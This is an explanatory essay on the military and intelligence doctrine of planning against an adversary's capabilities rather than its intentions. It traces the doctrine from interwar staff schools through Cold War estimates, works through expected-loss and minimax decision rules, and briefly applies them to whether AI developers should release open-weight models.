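# Planning against capabilities rather than intentions: a security doctrine and its use in AI release decisions

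## What does it mean to plan against capabilities rather than intentions?

The capabilities rule is the maxim in military planning and intelligence work that plans should rest on what an adversary can do, not on a judgment of what it will do. It began in the staff doctrine of armed forces, and during the Cold War it shaped how American intelligence agencies wrote about the Soviet Union. A company deciding whether to release an artificial intelligence (AI) model can reason similarly, sorting possible attackers by skill and resources and leaving aside how many of them would want to attack.

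People have used this maxim to defend several quite different practices. The word "capabilities" also has a technical meaning that is narrower than its everyday one.

### Capability, intention and threat

In *Notes on 'Capabilities' in National Intelligence*, Abbot Smith defined a capability as a course of action within the power of a foreign nation or organization which would affect the security interests of the United States if carried out. Smith, who in the 1950s was deputy chairman of the board that drafted the US government's national estimates, took the idea from military intelligence, where the test was the effect on a commander's mission. This definition differs from ordinary speech, in which a country's capabilities are its tanks, aircraft and soldiers. Under Smith's definition, an intelligence officer who has counted the enemy's aircraft must still work out what the enemy could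 do with them, given the distances, the weather and the bases.

"Can" here means "is physically able to." Smith conceded that a nation might be politically or morally unable to do something, in which case the act would not be a capability. But he did not trust anyone to judge this reliably. He pointed out that few people would have predicted that the Yugoslav leader Tito would turn against Stalin, or that the United States would abandon isolationism. He thought it safer to count every physically possible course as a capability, and to reject "many as improbable but none as impossible."

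Smith also distinguished gross from net capabilities. A gross capability is what a force could do unopposed, such as bombers reaching the capital, while a net capability takes the defenses into account. Commanders traditionally received gross capabilities from their intelligence officers and worked out the countermoves themselves. Smith argued that policymakers need the net figure, but they often could not get it when American forces were involved, because intelligence officers did not know US war plans and their military colleagues warned them against judging US policy. He cited the claim that Soviet forces could overrun continental Europe "within a relatively short period," which leaves unclear whether they would face all the resistance the West could offer or none.

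An intention is what an actor means to do, including what it would do only if circumstances changed. A government with no plan to attack this year may still intend to attack if a particular ally falls. Intentions are hard to study. In the foreword to *From the Mind to the Feet* (2011), an Air University essay collection on gauging an adversary's intent, the Pentagon official Hriar Cabayan wrote that almost all academics, analysts and operators regard intent as essential, yet "no coherent body of research" addresses it.

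A state can be capable of a harmful act without intending it. Smith's example was Britain, which could certainly have conquered Iceland and harmed American security by doing so. Nobody in Washington worried about this, because the conquest would have served no known British objective.

Defense analysts commonly combine the two in a formula: threat equals capability times intent. Helen Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traced it to a 1958 article by the political scientist J. David Singer, who put it a little differently:

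Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability × Estimated Intent

Singer's wording is more careful because the formula describes how dangerous an adversary looks to an observer, who relies on two estimates, either of which can be wrong.

Because the terms multiply, the perceived threat is zero if either of them is zero. Suppose each term ranges from zero to one. Britain's capability against Iceland is close to one and its intent is close to zero, so the product is close to zero. The product is also close to zero for a militant group that wants to destroy a capital but has no weapons. Now suppose an analyst puts a well-armed neighbor's capability at 0.9 and its intent at 0.01, which makes the threat 0.009. If the true intent is 0.05, the threat is five times as large, even with the same weapons. The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has a unit for intent, but they show how much the threat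 can depend on a small and uncertain quantity.

In these terms, a planner who follows the capabilities rule assigns every adversary the same level of intent, usually the maximum, and ranks threats by capability alone. Singer himself wanted to reduce threats by reducing capability. Greenhough recounts that he proposed transferring weapons to the custody of the United Nations. She notes that the Cold War threat ended instead because the intent disappeared when the Soviet Union fell.

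The formula treats capability and intent as separate quantities, but they affect each other. Singer (1970), in *Tensions, Political Settlement and Disarmament*, found it hard to deny "some sort of reciprocity" between national military capabilities and international tensions, and harder to say which comes first. A country that arms against a neighbor's capability may change that neighbor's intent.

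### Who makes the estimates

In the United States, the most formal source of the two estimates is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), a written judgment on a foreign question, agreed among the intelligence agencies, with their dissents recorded. Introducing a volume of declassified NIEs on Soviet strategic forces, the CIA (1996) explained that they were called "estimates" because their contents were to some degree speculative, and "national" because the agencies had concurred, or had at least dissented knowing what the others thought.

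The Office of National Estimates ran the process from 1950 to 1973. Its board, usually ten to fifteen senior officers, many with academic backgrounds, collected contributions from the agencies and wrote a draft. Representatives of the State Department, the armed services and other agencies then argued over the draft in a series of meetings, and a committee of agency heads approved the result. The Director of Central Intelligence, who led the CIA and, at least in title, the whole intelligence community, had the final say over the text. An agency that could not accept a passage dissented, normally in a footnote that gave its name and objections. In 1973 the director, William Colby, replaced the office with specialist National Intelligence Officers and involved the other agencies in the drafting from the start.

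A dissent could turn out to be the better judgment. Raymond Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* describes one from August 1951, when most estimates stressed the danger that Moscow would start a war. The Director of Naval Intelligence dissented from a guarded estimate and wrote that the Soviet Union was unlikely to choose general war deliberately in 1952. Five months later, the agencies jointly reached much the same conclusion.

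Estimates also affected budgets. In its introduction, the CIA says they involved strategy, politics and military procurement as well as analysis, and acknowledges that a single fact could matter a great deal to some institution's resources, apart from its importance for national policy. For example, an air force that estimates the enemy's bombers is also, in effect, estimating how many fighters it needs.

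### Worst-case and most-likely estimates

An estimator who does not know a number still has to choose one. A most-likely estimate is the value the evidence best supports, while a worst-case estimate is the most dangerous value that is still plausible.

Garthoff found both kinds in the Cold War estimates, sometimes side by side. Nobody asked directly whether American policy should deal with the likeliest threat or the most dangerous one. That was a choice for policymakers, but intelligence officers at times made it for them by hedging toward the worst plausible case. They thought this prudent because an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate, they believed, would only mean buying more defense than the country needed.

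Between 1955 and 1957 the agencies projected that the Soviet Union would have 700 to 800 heavy bombers, and the projections fed a public outcry over a "bomber gap" in Moscow's favor. The Soviet Union never fielded more than 150, plus 50 fitted out as refueling tankers. By 1958 the CIA had lowered the figure by studying Soviet aircraft factories, partly through U-2 reconnaissance flights. Garthoff attributes the overestimate to thin information about current production and mistaken assumptions about what the Soviet military would require. But in roughly the same years the agencies underestimated the Soviet medium bomber force, so a bias toward the worst case cannot explain all their errors.

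Worst-case estimating is easy to confuse with the capabilities rule, but the two are independent. The rule determines what analysts estimate, while worst-case estimating is a way to choose an answer when the evidence runs out. An analyst can follow the rule without assuming the worst, for example by giving a most-likely figure for enemy bombers without mentioning intent. An analyst can also assume the worst about intentions. In December 1950 the agencies wrote that "the possibility cannot be disregarded" that Moscow had already decided on general war, which was a worst-case judgment about what Soviet leaders meant to do.

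### Four claims in one maxim

Suppose a country learns that its neighbor has just acquired its first long-range bombers, a hundred of them. The country's general staff says to plan against capabilities rather than intentions, which could mean any of four things.

In the most modest version, analysts should list everything of consequence that the bombers could do: raid the capital, destroy airfields on the first morning of a war, mine the harbors, or stay on their runways as a warning to others. This takes little effort, and it keeps an analyst from leaving out, without telling the commander, a possibility that later comes true. According to Smith, the stricter military teaching forbade leaving out any course of action on grounds of improbability. He thought national estimates could not go that far, because the list for any sizable country would be too long to use. He cut his own lists to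 between two and six courses of action, discarding the trivial and the unlikely. He considered a course unlikely if it served none of the country's objectives, went against the political, moral or psychological compulsions on its rulers, or would demand too great a sacrifice from them. These are all judgments about intention. Even so, he kept some improbable courses, such as a Soviet war against the United States, because they were too important to leave out.

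A more demanding staff wants the country to prepare for everything on the list, with shelters in the capital, hardened airfields and minesweepers in every port. Smith wrote that some officers thought a commander must treat every enemy capability as if it were certain to be carried out. He called this "somewhat academic" and doubted that any competent commander had ever acted on it. Part of the difficulty is that preparing for every course on a fixed budget means preparing less well for each, and the staff cannot decide where to accept weaker preparation without some idea of what the neighbor is likely to do.

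Procurement officers also tend to conclude that the country should buy forces against the worst course on the list. The neighbor has a hundred bombers now, but its factories might build eight hundred within ten years, so the officers would order enough fighters to meet eight hundred. That order commits far more money than making a list does, and it rests on a forecast of what the neighbor will choose to build. It can also change what the neighbor builds, because a neighbor that bought its bombers out of fear may respond to a large order of fighters by buying more. Garthoff's main criticism of the Cold War estimators is that they treated Soviet intentions and programs as fixed facts to be discovered, when Soviet leaders were partly reacting to American policy, including policy based on the estimates.

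A minister who sees a neighbor's bombers and concludes that the neighbor plans to attack is inferring what an adversary wants from what it has. This inference is common, but it contradicts the rule, which was supposed to keep judgments about intention out of the plan. Garthoff observed it in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when the growth of Soviet offensive forces revived a tendency to see offensive intentions behind them. Two decades earlier, analysts had been able to acknowledge that Soviet leaders built such forces partly for deterrence. Weapons do give some evidence of purpose, since a country with no bombers is not about to launch a bombing campaign. But a country might have a hundred bombers because it plans aggression, wants deterrence or prestige, or has an air force that succeeded in getting funding.

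These claims need separate defenses. An argument for a complete list does not justify having enough fighters to counter eight hundred bombers, and arguments for the list or the fighters do not justify any claim by the minister about what the neighbor wants.

### The AI terms and the question

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. When a developer publishes an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machines and modify it. The developer cannot then recall it. People can use a closed model only through the developer's service, where the developer can monitor use and withdraw access.

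Uplift is how much having the model increases an attacker's chance of success. If a group would succeed 2% of the time without the model and 5% with it, the uplift is three percentage points. An attacker tier is a class of possible attackers grouped by skill, money, time and organization. In a simple scheme, the tiers might be lone amateurs, trained specialists, funded teams and state agencies. A capability-only tier is defined without considering motive, deterrence or how many people are likely to try.

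A developer can estimate the uplift for each tier of attackers and how much damage they could do, and decide whether to release a model on that basis alone. It can also estimate how many of them would try and what might stop them. This is harder, for the same reasons that intentions were hard to estimate in the Cold War, and the capabilities rule seems to justify skipping it. But the general staff in the bomber example knew which neighbor it was worried about, while a developer that publishes a model is dealing with a large number of strangers, most of whom mean no harm. This difference raises the question of whether a developer may decide on release by looking only at what attackers could do.

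## Where did the rule come from, and did it ever mean ignoring intentions?

The capabilities rule entered American military teaching after the First World War. It corrected an older method, in which officers tried to work out what the enemy intended and planned around the answer. Some officers came to treat the rule as a ban on estimating intentions. The written doctrine was less strict, and in the mid-1950s officers and intelligence officials argued over how much room it should leave for estimating intentions.

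### A British precedent

Eyre Crowe, a British Foreign Office official, had already made a similar argument in January 1907, in a long memorandum on Britain's relations with France and Germany. Crowe suggested that Germany was either deliberately seeking dominance in Europe and at sea or drifting, with no such plan, under a confused and restless leadership. He thought the British government did not have to decide which was true, because a Germany that became dominant without planning to would be as dangerous as one that had planned it.

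This is a fair early statement of one reason for the rule, but the memorandum as a whole does not follow it. Crowe spent many pages inferring Germany's aims from its past behavior. He could set intention aside at the end only because both explanations led him to the same policy of accepting Germany's legitimate claims and standing firm against encroachment.

### The staff schools after the First World War

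Harold Kehm's *Notes on Some Aspects of Intelligence Estimates*, published in the CIA's in-house journal *Studies in Intelligence* in 1956, describes how the military rule began. Intelligence officers had been taught to estimate the enemy's mission, deduce from it what the enemy might do, and work out how this would affect their own side's options. After the war the Army dropped this method because it brought "too much clairvoyance" into solving military problems. Critics also thought it came too close to urging officers to guess the worst the enemy could do and stake everything on that guess.

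The second complaint is easy to overlook because people also use the rule to justify preparing for the worst case. But the officers who introduced it wanted to stop commanders from basing their plans on any single enemy move, including the most dangerous one.

Kehm recalled how an instructor at the Army's Command and General Staff School argued for the rule just before the Second World War. The instructor showed that the German general Alexander von Kluck had once changed his mind four times in a day and issued three different orders. (The CIA's online text of Kehm's paper misprints the name as "von Muck.") An opponent who knew Kluck's intentions in the morning would have been wrong about them by the afternoon. The example suits a battlefield, where plans change by the hour, but it proves little about governments. Kehm thought a nation's intentions were easier to determine than a commander's,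 because outsiders can observe the past actions, internal politics and economic circumstances that shape them.

French officers were making the same case. Colonel Jean-Charles Bernis, who published a book on field intelligence in 1934, favored the method of capabilities over a "method of intentions" that he associated with the Germans. One of his examples closely resembles the Kluck story. In August 1914 Kluck's neighbor, General Karl von Bülow, was pursuing a retreating French army near Guise. Bernis counted four distinct intentions that Bülow formed in twenty-four hours, all based on the assumption that the French would keep retreating, and three that the French commander formed as his orders changed. The French then turned and attacked, to the Germans' complete surprise. Both stories include the numbers four and three, so the American instructor may have been retelling this one with the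 wrong general.

Bernis also thought that estimating intentions encourages wishful thinking. A commander anxious to accomplish his mission persuades himself that the enemy intends whatever would make it possible. In August 1870 the Germans planned a maneuver on the assumption that the French marshal Bazaine meant to retreat to Verdun. Bernis said historians still doubted whether Bazaine had any intention at all at the time.

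Bernis wanted the staff to group the enemy's possible maneuvers into a few hypotheses instead of guessing. The hypotheses together had to cover every maneuver that could affect the commander's plan, and all the maneuvers within one hypothesis had to affect the plan in the same way. This keeps the list short without requiring anyone to judge what the enemy prefers.

He illustrated the need for it with the French 40th Division, which marched north on 22 August 1914 to guard the flank of its corps. Its orders contained no information about the enemy and provided only for a counterattack against forces coming from Fontoy. Bernis listed the possibilities the staff should have considered: the Germans might attack the neighboring division, the 40th, or both at once, or they might already hold the position the division was marching to. Each called for a different response, and the staff had prepared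 none. The Germans attacked from several directions, and by the next day the division had fallen back some 25 kilometers. The case is strong evidence against ignoring the enemy but weaker evidence against estimating intentions, because the staff had not estimated anything.

This French teaching reached American schools by at least one direct route. According to Mike Bigelow, an Army command historian, Major Edwin Schwien graduated from the French war college, taught at the Command and General Staff School from 1932 to 1936, and published *Combat Intelligence* in 1936. Schwien drew most of his historical examples from French experience in the war. He wanted commanders to plan around the enemy's capabilities and thought it dangerous to look for intentions, because the signs of them can mislead. Bernis's translator, evidently writing for an American staff course, recommended adding Bernis's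 ideas to "our present system for the Estimate of the Situation." Kehm does not mention the French, so how much the Army drew on them remains uncertain.

### What the manuals told officers to do

The Navy taught the rule with more qualifications. The U.S. Naval War College's *Sound Military Decision* (1942), a planning manual first published in 1936, defines capabilities as actions that a force can carry out "unless forestalled or prevented." It says a commander should consider "everything that the enemy can do which may materially influence" his own options. The College taught commanders to look beyond the enemy's intentions because these are "also subject to change," even when a commander knows them for certain, for example from a captured plan.

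But the College wrote only that the commander is "not exclusively interested" in intentions, and the procedure that follows uses them at several points. The commander puts himself in the enemy's position and asks what situation the enemy wants to create or preserve. He looks at the enemy's known policies, recent actions and placement of forces. If this evidence supports a conclusion, he may use it to shorten the list of enemy actions he considers. Otherwise, he lists every enemy action that could materially affect his plans.

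He then asks whether each action on the list would serve the enemy's purpose, whether the enemy could carry it out, and whether the enemy would accept the likely losses. If he has reasonable doubt about whether an action is feasible, he keeps it on the list. He ranks the remaining actions by likelihood where he has grounds to, and when in doubt he puts the more dangerous ones higher. Finally, he imagines each of his own plans against each enemy action and compares the results.

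The questions about purpose and cost concern what the enemy wants. The College accepted such judgments as long as the commander had evidence for them and did not base his plan on a single answer. Danger affected the ranking of enemy actions only when he could not tell which was more likely.

Kehm found a similar provision in FM 30-5, the Army's field manual on intelligence. It required the intelligence officer to tell the commander the relative probability of each enemy capability, wherever the evidence supported a conclusion. Kehm complained that people too often forgot this requirement. He did not say which edition he was using, so it is unclear from his account how early the provision appeared. But by the mid-1950s, an officer who had evidence and still refused to say which enemy action was likelier was departing from the Army's own manual.

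The stricter version seems to have spread as an attitude among officers. According to Kehm, they came to see anyone who wanted to base estimates on intentions as badly brought up, and likened the practice to mind-reading or using a ouija board. He thought critics of the rule objected more to this prejudice than to the doctrine itself.

### Kirtland's objection and Smith's adaptation

One of those critics was Colonel Sanford Kirtland, who in April 1954 wrote a thesis at the Air War College called *The Hazards and Advantages of Estimates of Enemy Intentions*. The CIA journal's reviewer stressed that it was "no hatchet job." Kirtland took the hazards seriously, including mirror-imaging, which means assuming that an adversary thinks like one's own side and shares its values. An American officer trying to predict the enemy's actions may describe what he would do himself. Kirtland also warned that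 a plan based on a shrewd guess fails badly if the guess is wrong.

Kirtland's main objection was that a commander who plans on capabilities alone needs "a preponderance of force." Only a side much stronger than its enemy can prepare for everything the enemy might do, and Kirtland did not think the United States was still that strong. He also argued that the rule always leads to conservative decisions and neglects capabilities the enemy has yet to develop.

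Abbot Smith came to the subject from the civilian side. The CIA was new and had no doctrine of its own, so it borrowed from the armed forces, and Smith thought the idea of capabilities was the most conspicuous borrowing. He liked the idea because it could be taught. He wrote that predicting what a country will do takes a good deal of luck and divination, but that "soothsaying is reduced to a minimum" when setting out what a country can do.

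His adaptation nevertheless brought back judgments about intention, because it let analysts use tests of objectives, compulsions and cost to rule out improbable courses of action. He gave an American preventive war against the Soviet Union as an example of a course that political and moral compulsions made unlikely. He was wary of these tests himself, since a country's objectives change and often conflict. Nobody in the mid-1950s could be sure, for example, what West Germany would want later.

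The test of cost excluded almost nothing, because most ruinous courses of action had already failed one of the other tests, and the rest were mostly wars, which Smith kept in anyway. Analysts would still mention in an estimate that South Korea could attack the North, or that the Chinese Nationalists on Taiwan could invade the mainland, even if they expected neither.

Smith called the choice of what to leave out possibly the most crucial decision in the process. He criticized some past estimates for discussing only the course the agencies expected. He thought policymakers were entitled to see several alternatives, with the reasons for thinking each more or less likely, and to decide for themselves which to plan on.

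### Kehm's reply

Kehm answered both men in the same issue as Smith's paper. He disliked Smith's distinction between gross capabilities, which ignore opposition, and net capabilities, which allow for it. Without any opposition "the Soviets can do almost anything," he wrote, so a truly gross capability is limitless and of no practical use. He argued that there are as many net capabilities as there are situations, rather than one fixed quantity like a company's net income. The Soviet ability to start a small war in Thailand, for example, would depend on whether and when Burma and Thailand's treaty allies supported it.

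He needed a similar distinction himself, so his objection is not a reason to abandon it. He proposed estimating "basic" capabilities, such as how many hydrogen bombs and bombers the Soviet Union could have by 1959, and working out separately what it could do with them under stated assumptions. A claim about what an adversary can do means little until the analyst specifies who would resist and with what. Kehm and Smith both wanted to use war games to work out the effect of that resistance. Kehm insisted that intelligence officers and planners play them together, because neither group knew enough about both sides.

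He then called Kirtland's claim that only the stronger side could use the rule "clearly erroneous," and compared it to saying that people in debt cannot use arithmetic. A weak commander, he argued, can still compare each of his options against each thing the enemy might do and find the one that would hurt him least.

This answers part of the objection. Suppose a commander has one reserve division and the enemy can attack across either of two bridges. He can send the reserve to the north bridge, send it to the south bridge, or hold it between them. If one of these is best whichever bridge the enemy uses, he does not need to know the enemy's intentions. If none is, knowing what the enemy can do is not enough, and he must also estimate how likely each attack is or decide which loss would be worst. FM 30-5 allowed the intelligence officer to supply those probabilities, so Kirtland's objection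 is much stronger against the strict rule than against the manual.

Kehm largely accepted that the rule leads to conservative decisions, but said that leaders deciding matters of life and death usually are conservative and usually should be. He blamed excessive caution on misuse of the rule. One officer, who later became a general, taught his subordinates to choose the plan with the best chance against the enemy's most dangerous capability. Kehm called this a return to the old doctrine, because it assumes that the enemy will do one particular thing. Under the actual rule, a commander weighs each plan against everything the enemy could do, and may then choose a slightly riskier one because it would take fewer resources or less time.

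Kehm wrote that the complaint about future capabilities was "of the very flimsiest cloth." A planner forecasts what the enemy will be able to do on the day of the operation, and a planner who relied on intentions would have to forecast those too.

After defending the doctrine, Kehm conceded much of Kirtland's conclusion. He thought the Army's teaching "probably goes too far in playing down intentions-analysis," though going to the opposite extreme would be worse. He considered the enemy's attitudes as much a fact as its weapons. For example, Japanese troops in the Second World War were so thoroughly trained to fight to the death that their physical ability to do anything else hardly mattered. He also thought the rule gave lazy officers an excuse to forecast capabilities once and stop. Germany's ability to oppose a landing in Normandy shrank continually between September 1943 and June 1944,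 and only officers who kept revising their estimates would have known.

He proposed adding a paragraph on enemy intentions to the Army's standard estimate form. It would either report that there were no reliable indications or set out the evidence for a particular intention. He wanted this material labeled because a commander should know when he is reading a judgment about the enemy's mind. The journal's reviewer of Kirtland had the same worry. Intelligence officers sometimes estimate intentions whatever the doctrine, and an officer who does so without noticing may present speculation as confidently as a count of tanks.

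### The view from warning intelligence

Cynthia Grabo, who spent much of her career in the US offices responsible for warning of an attack, later criticized the rule as a limit on national intelligence. In *Anticipating Surprise*, a handbook she first wrote in classified form in the early 1970s, she accepted that a commander in the field should prepare for what the force in front of him can do. But a government that asks for warning wants to know whether an adversary will attack, and a neighbor's army may be able to invade for decades without doing so. She also rejected the belief that analysts can measure capabilities but cannot judge intentions, a belief that the disputes over Soviet missiles would severely test.

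Her distinction between the commander and the government fits the rule's history. The officers who developed the rule after 1918 were thinking about armies already at war. Bülow's staff knew the French were hostile and only had to work out which maneuver they would choose. Kehm noted that the Army taught the rule for combat intelligence, but that since at least the Second World War it had told officers to consider both capabilities and intentions for strategic intelligence. In peacetime the larger uncertainty is whether the other side will attack at all, and a method for listing an enemy's possible maneuvers was never designed to resolve that.

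## When is it right to leave intentions out of a decision?

A government that leaves intentions out of a peacetime decision commits money, and may alarm a neighbor, without asking how likely an attack is. Defenders of the capabilities rule give four reasons for leaving intentions out: forces are easier to observe than motives, motives can change before a country has time to build a defense, adversaries lie, and preparing too little is worse than preparing too much. Each reason holds only under certain conditions. Whether it settles a decision depends mostly on what the defense costs compared with the loss it would prevent, and on how the adversary responds.

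### The reasons for the rule

Nobody in the 1950s could measure intentions as precisely as capabilities, and Kehm thought this justified the Army's stress on "measurable physical facts." Sebastian Rosato, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, made a more general argument in *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, a 2015 policy brief from International Security. Even in an open democracy, only a handful of people know about plans to use force against a major rival, and they keep those plans secret. Broader goals are hardly easier to establish, since scholars who can read the archives still disagree about whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted security or domination of Europe.

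But a weapon's capability can be hard to judge even when the weapon is visible. In the 1960s American intelligence could not at first tell whether a new Soviet defensive system called Tallinn could stop aircraft, missiles or both. According to the State Department's history of the period, the Joint Chiefs of Staff cited the system as proof of hostile intent and as a reason to build an American missile defense. Analysts later concluded that Tallinn was weak and posed no major threat to American retaliation. Its capability had been about as uncertain as the motive behind it, as was also true of the 1950s estimates of Soviet bombers and forecasts of a Soviet missile lead.

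One argument for leaving intentions out is that they can change faster than a country can arm. Jervis (1978) pointed out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that no government can bind its successors, so a neighbor that is content today may be dissatisfied in ten years. A fleet takes years to build, but a new leader can take office in a day, so a country that starts building only when its neighbor turns hostile may finish too late.

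A country has more reason to leave intentions out of a decision when waiting to learn them is dangerous. Jervis compared Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was an island with stable politics, and could stop an aggressor once its intentions were clear. Austria had strong powers on its borders and would have been in grave danger by then. Both knew equally little about what other governments would want in future, but Austria had much better reason to act before finding out.

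Deception makes evidence about motives less reliable. Rosato argued that a state planning an attack has reason to look peaceful, while a peaceful state may want to look aggressive to deter others. Kehm accepted that deception was a real danger. But adversaries can also hide their forces, and Rosato cited the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping's advice to conceal capacities as well as interests and plans. Deception is therefore a reason to rely on capabilities only where forces are harder to hide than plans. An air force needs runways that a satellite can photograph, but a small group can make a weapon in a rented room without any such visible facilities.

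The last reason is the harm a mistake could do. In December 1962 Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, advised President Kennedy on how many nuclear weapons to buy. Michael Krepon's *Action, Reaction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014) quotes part of the conversation. McNamara said that all the estimates were uncertain and that the country could not risk having too few weapons. He recommended that it "take that requirement and double it and buy it."

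A decision about whether to buy a defense has to include some estimate of how likely the disaster is. Losing a nuclear war is worse than buying too many missiles, but nearly every disaster is worse than buying the defense against it, and many of those defenses are ones nobody should buy. A flood would cost a homeowner far more than a flood wall, for example, but people who live on hilltops don't build flood walls because their houses are unlikely to flood.

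### How likely does an attack have to be?

Suppose that a defense costs C and completely prevents a loss of L, and that an adversary who is able to attack will do so with probability q. A country with no defense has an expected loss of q times L, which is the loss multiplied by its chance of happening. A country with the defense pays C whether or not an attack comes. Defending has the lower expected cost when qL is greater than C, or in other words when

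q > C / L

Intention affects this test only through q, and a planner needs to know only whether q is above or below C/L.

Let L be 1,000, in any unit. If the defense costs 2, the threshold is 0.2%, so an analyst who puts the chance of attack at 1% and another who puts it at 30% will both recommend the defense. If the defense costs 200, the threshold is 20%. The two analysts now disagree about what to do, and the planner has to decide whose estimate of the adversary is closer to the truth.

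The planner can calculate the value of studying the adversary in the same way. Suppose q is equally likely, in the planner's view, to be 5% or 40%. The average is 22.5%, which is above 20%, so without further study the planner pays 200 for the defense. If a study revealed that q was 40%, the planner would still pay 200, but if it revealed that q was 5%, the planner would skip the defense and accept an expected loss of 50. The average of 200 and 50 is 125, which is 75 less than the planner would pay without the study, so the study is worth up to 75. When the defense costs 2, the planner buys it whichever figure is true, so the study is worth nothing.

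The case for the capabilities rule is strongest when protection is cheap compared with the damage, because arguing over motives is then a waste of effort. Even then, the planner has made a small judgment about intention by assuming that q is above 0.2%. For a British conquest of Iceland, Smith's example of a capability nobody feared, q might well be lower.

The cost of cheap defenses also adds up. A country that faces a hundred separate dangers, and can guard against each for 2, needs 200 to guard against them all. If it has only 100, it has to leave half of them uncovered. If all the dangers threaten the same loss, the only sensible way to choose is by how likely each one is, which depends partly on intentions. A planner who is right to ignore intentions when judging a single defense may therefore still need to consider them when dividing the whole budget.

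The test can also apply to the decision to release an AI model, with C standing for the benefits of release. In every case, C has to include everything the defender gives up, of which money may be the smallest part.

### Deciding without a probability

Some planners would say they have no usable estimate of q and should decide without one. There are two well-known ways to do this.

The minimax rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is a loss of C with the defense and a loss of L without it. A planner who follows minimax therefore buys any defense that costs less than the loss it prevents, even one that costs 999 to prevent a loss of 1,000.

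Minimax regret is less extreme. Regret is the difference between what a choice cost and what the best choice would have cost, given what the adversary did. If the planner defends and no attack comes, the regret is C, the wasted money. If the planner does not defend and an attack comes, the regret is L minus C, because the best choice would still have cost C. The planner picks the option with the smaller maximum regret, so they defend only when C is less than half of L.

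| Cost of preventing a loss of 1,000 | Lowest expected loss | Minimax | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Defend if q is above 0.2% | Defend | Defend |
| 200 | Defend if q is above 20% | Defend | Defend |
| 600 | Defend if q is above 60% | Defend | Do not defend |

In this simple choice, both methods still involve a judgment about intention. Minimax gives the same answers as the expected-loss test with q set at 100%, and minimax regret the same answers as with q set at 50%. Kehm's objection to planning only against the enemy's most dangerous capability rested on the same point.

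Jervis reprinted part of a British army memorandum from 1903 that follows minimax closely. Britain was considering a railway toward Seistan, on the border of Persia and Afghanistan, and feared that Russia would build one. The memorandum's writer compared three outcomes. If only Britain built, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better or worse off. The writer concluded that Britain should build.

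Jervis noted that the memorandum never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build, and thought this strongly biased the analysis. Including it would not have changed the answer under strict minimax, because the worst result of not building would still be a Russian railway with no British one. But it could have mattered to someone who asked how likely Russia was to build, and whether a British railway would make that more likely.

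Minimax is easier to defend when a country could not recover from the loss. Expected loss treats a 10% chance of losing 1,000 as equal to a certain loss of 100, which makes sense for an insurer with thousands of policies but less sense for a country, which can be destroyed only once. A planner can allow for this by setting L very high, which lowers the threshold but still leaves some defenses too expensive.

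Cryptography has a worst-case assumption that works well. Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains everything except the key, and designers now routinely assume that the enemy knows the system. They do not ask who would want to read the messages or how hard anyone would try. The assumption requires little extra work. Each extra bit (binary digit) in a key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, while the user hardly notices. In the Advanced Encryption Standard, a widely used cipher, going from a 128-bit key to a 256-bit key adds four rounds of scrambling to the original ten.

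Even cryptographers stop planning for the worst case when doing so becomes too difficult. An enemy with unlimited computing power could try every key, and complete secrecy against such an enemy requires a secret key at least as long as the message. Keys that long are hard to distribute, so most users settle for ciphers that such an enemy could break.

### When the adversary responds to the defense

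So far q has stayed the same whatever the planner does. A longer encryption key probably doesn't change q, because the key threatens nobody. But weapons often threaten somebody, even when a country buys them only to protect itself.

Let L be 1,000 again, and suppose that a defense costs 50 and stops 80% of attacks. If q is 10%, the expected loss is 100 without the defense and 70 with it, made up of the 50 spent on the defense and 20 from attacks that get through. The country should therefore build the defense if q will stay at 10%. But suppose the adversary takes the new defense as a sign of preparation for war, and q rises to 30%. The expected loss from attacks that get through is then 60, and the total is 110, which is 10 more than if the country had not built the defense.

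In this example, the defense is worth building as long as q stays below 25% once it is built. If q stays at 10% but the adversary buys enough extra missiles that the defense stops only 40% of attacks, the expected loss is again 110. A defense may also discourage the adversary, and if q falls to 2%, the expected loss is 54. If the defense stopped every attack, the expected loss would be 50 whatever the adversary did, so the simple threshold works for near-perfect protection but can mislead for anything less.

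A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. Jervis contrasted this with ordinary life, where a person can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy of that size could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies. The Foreign Secretary, Edward Grey, argued that German naval superiority would put Britain at risk of conquest, while no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis thought this was half correct. The German fleet was aimed at Britain, but the British overlooked how vulnerable German trade and colonies were to the British fleet.

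A government that does not see this may misread how others respond to its arms. During Senate hearings on the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that no country had cause to fear the treaty unless it was contemplating aggression. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection would be evidence of aggressive plans. Jervis thought that statesmen who reason this way see money as the only cost of arming and believe that buying more arms is always the safe choice. In his view, the loss of cooperation and the greater danger of unnecessary arms races and wars matter more than the money.

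McNamara came to hold something like this view while continuing to plan for the worst. In *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara*, McNamara (1967) said that the United States deterred nuclear attack by being able to destroy the attacker's society even after a surprise first strike, which he called assured destruction. Planners deciding what forces this required had to be conservative about both an aggressor's capabilities and his intentions, he said, because "security depends upon assuming a worst plausible case." He did not believe that the Soviet Union was trying to acquire the means to destroy American retaliatory forces in a first strike, but he called the question "in a sense" irrelevant because the United States would keep its ability to retaliate whatever the Soviets intended.

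The threshold test supports McNamara on the main point. When L is the destruction of a country, C/L is tiny, and almost any doubt about Soviet intentions justifies having a retaliatory force. But to decide how large that force should be, the planner has to compare the cost of each addition with the extra loss it prevents, which shrinks as the force grows. By McNamara's own figures, the alert forces alone carried more than 2,200 weapons, and 400 of those could kill more than a third of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. Some of the surplus was insurance against a surprise attack, but the stakes of nuclear war as a whole cannot justify each additional weapon.

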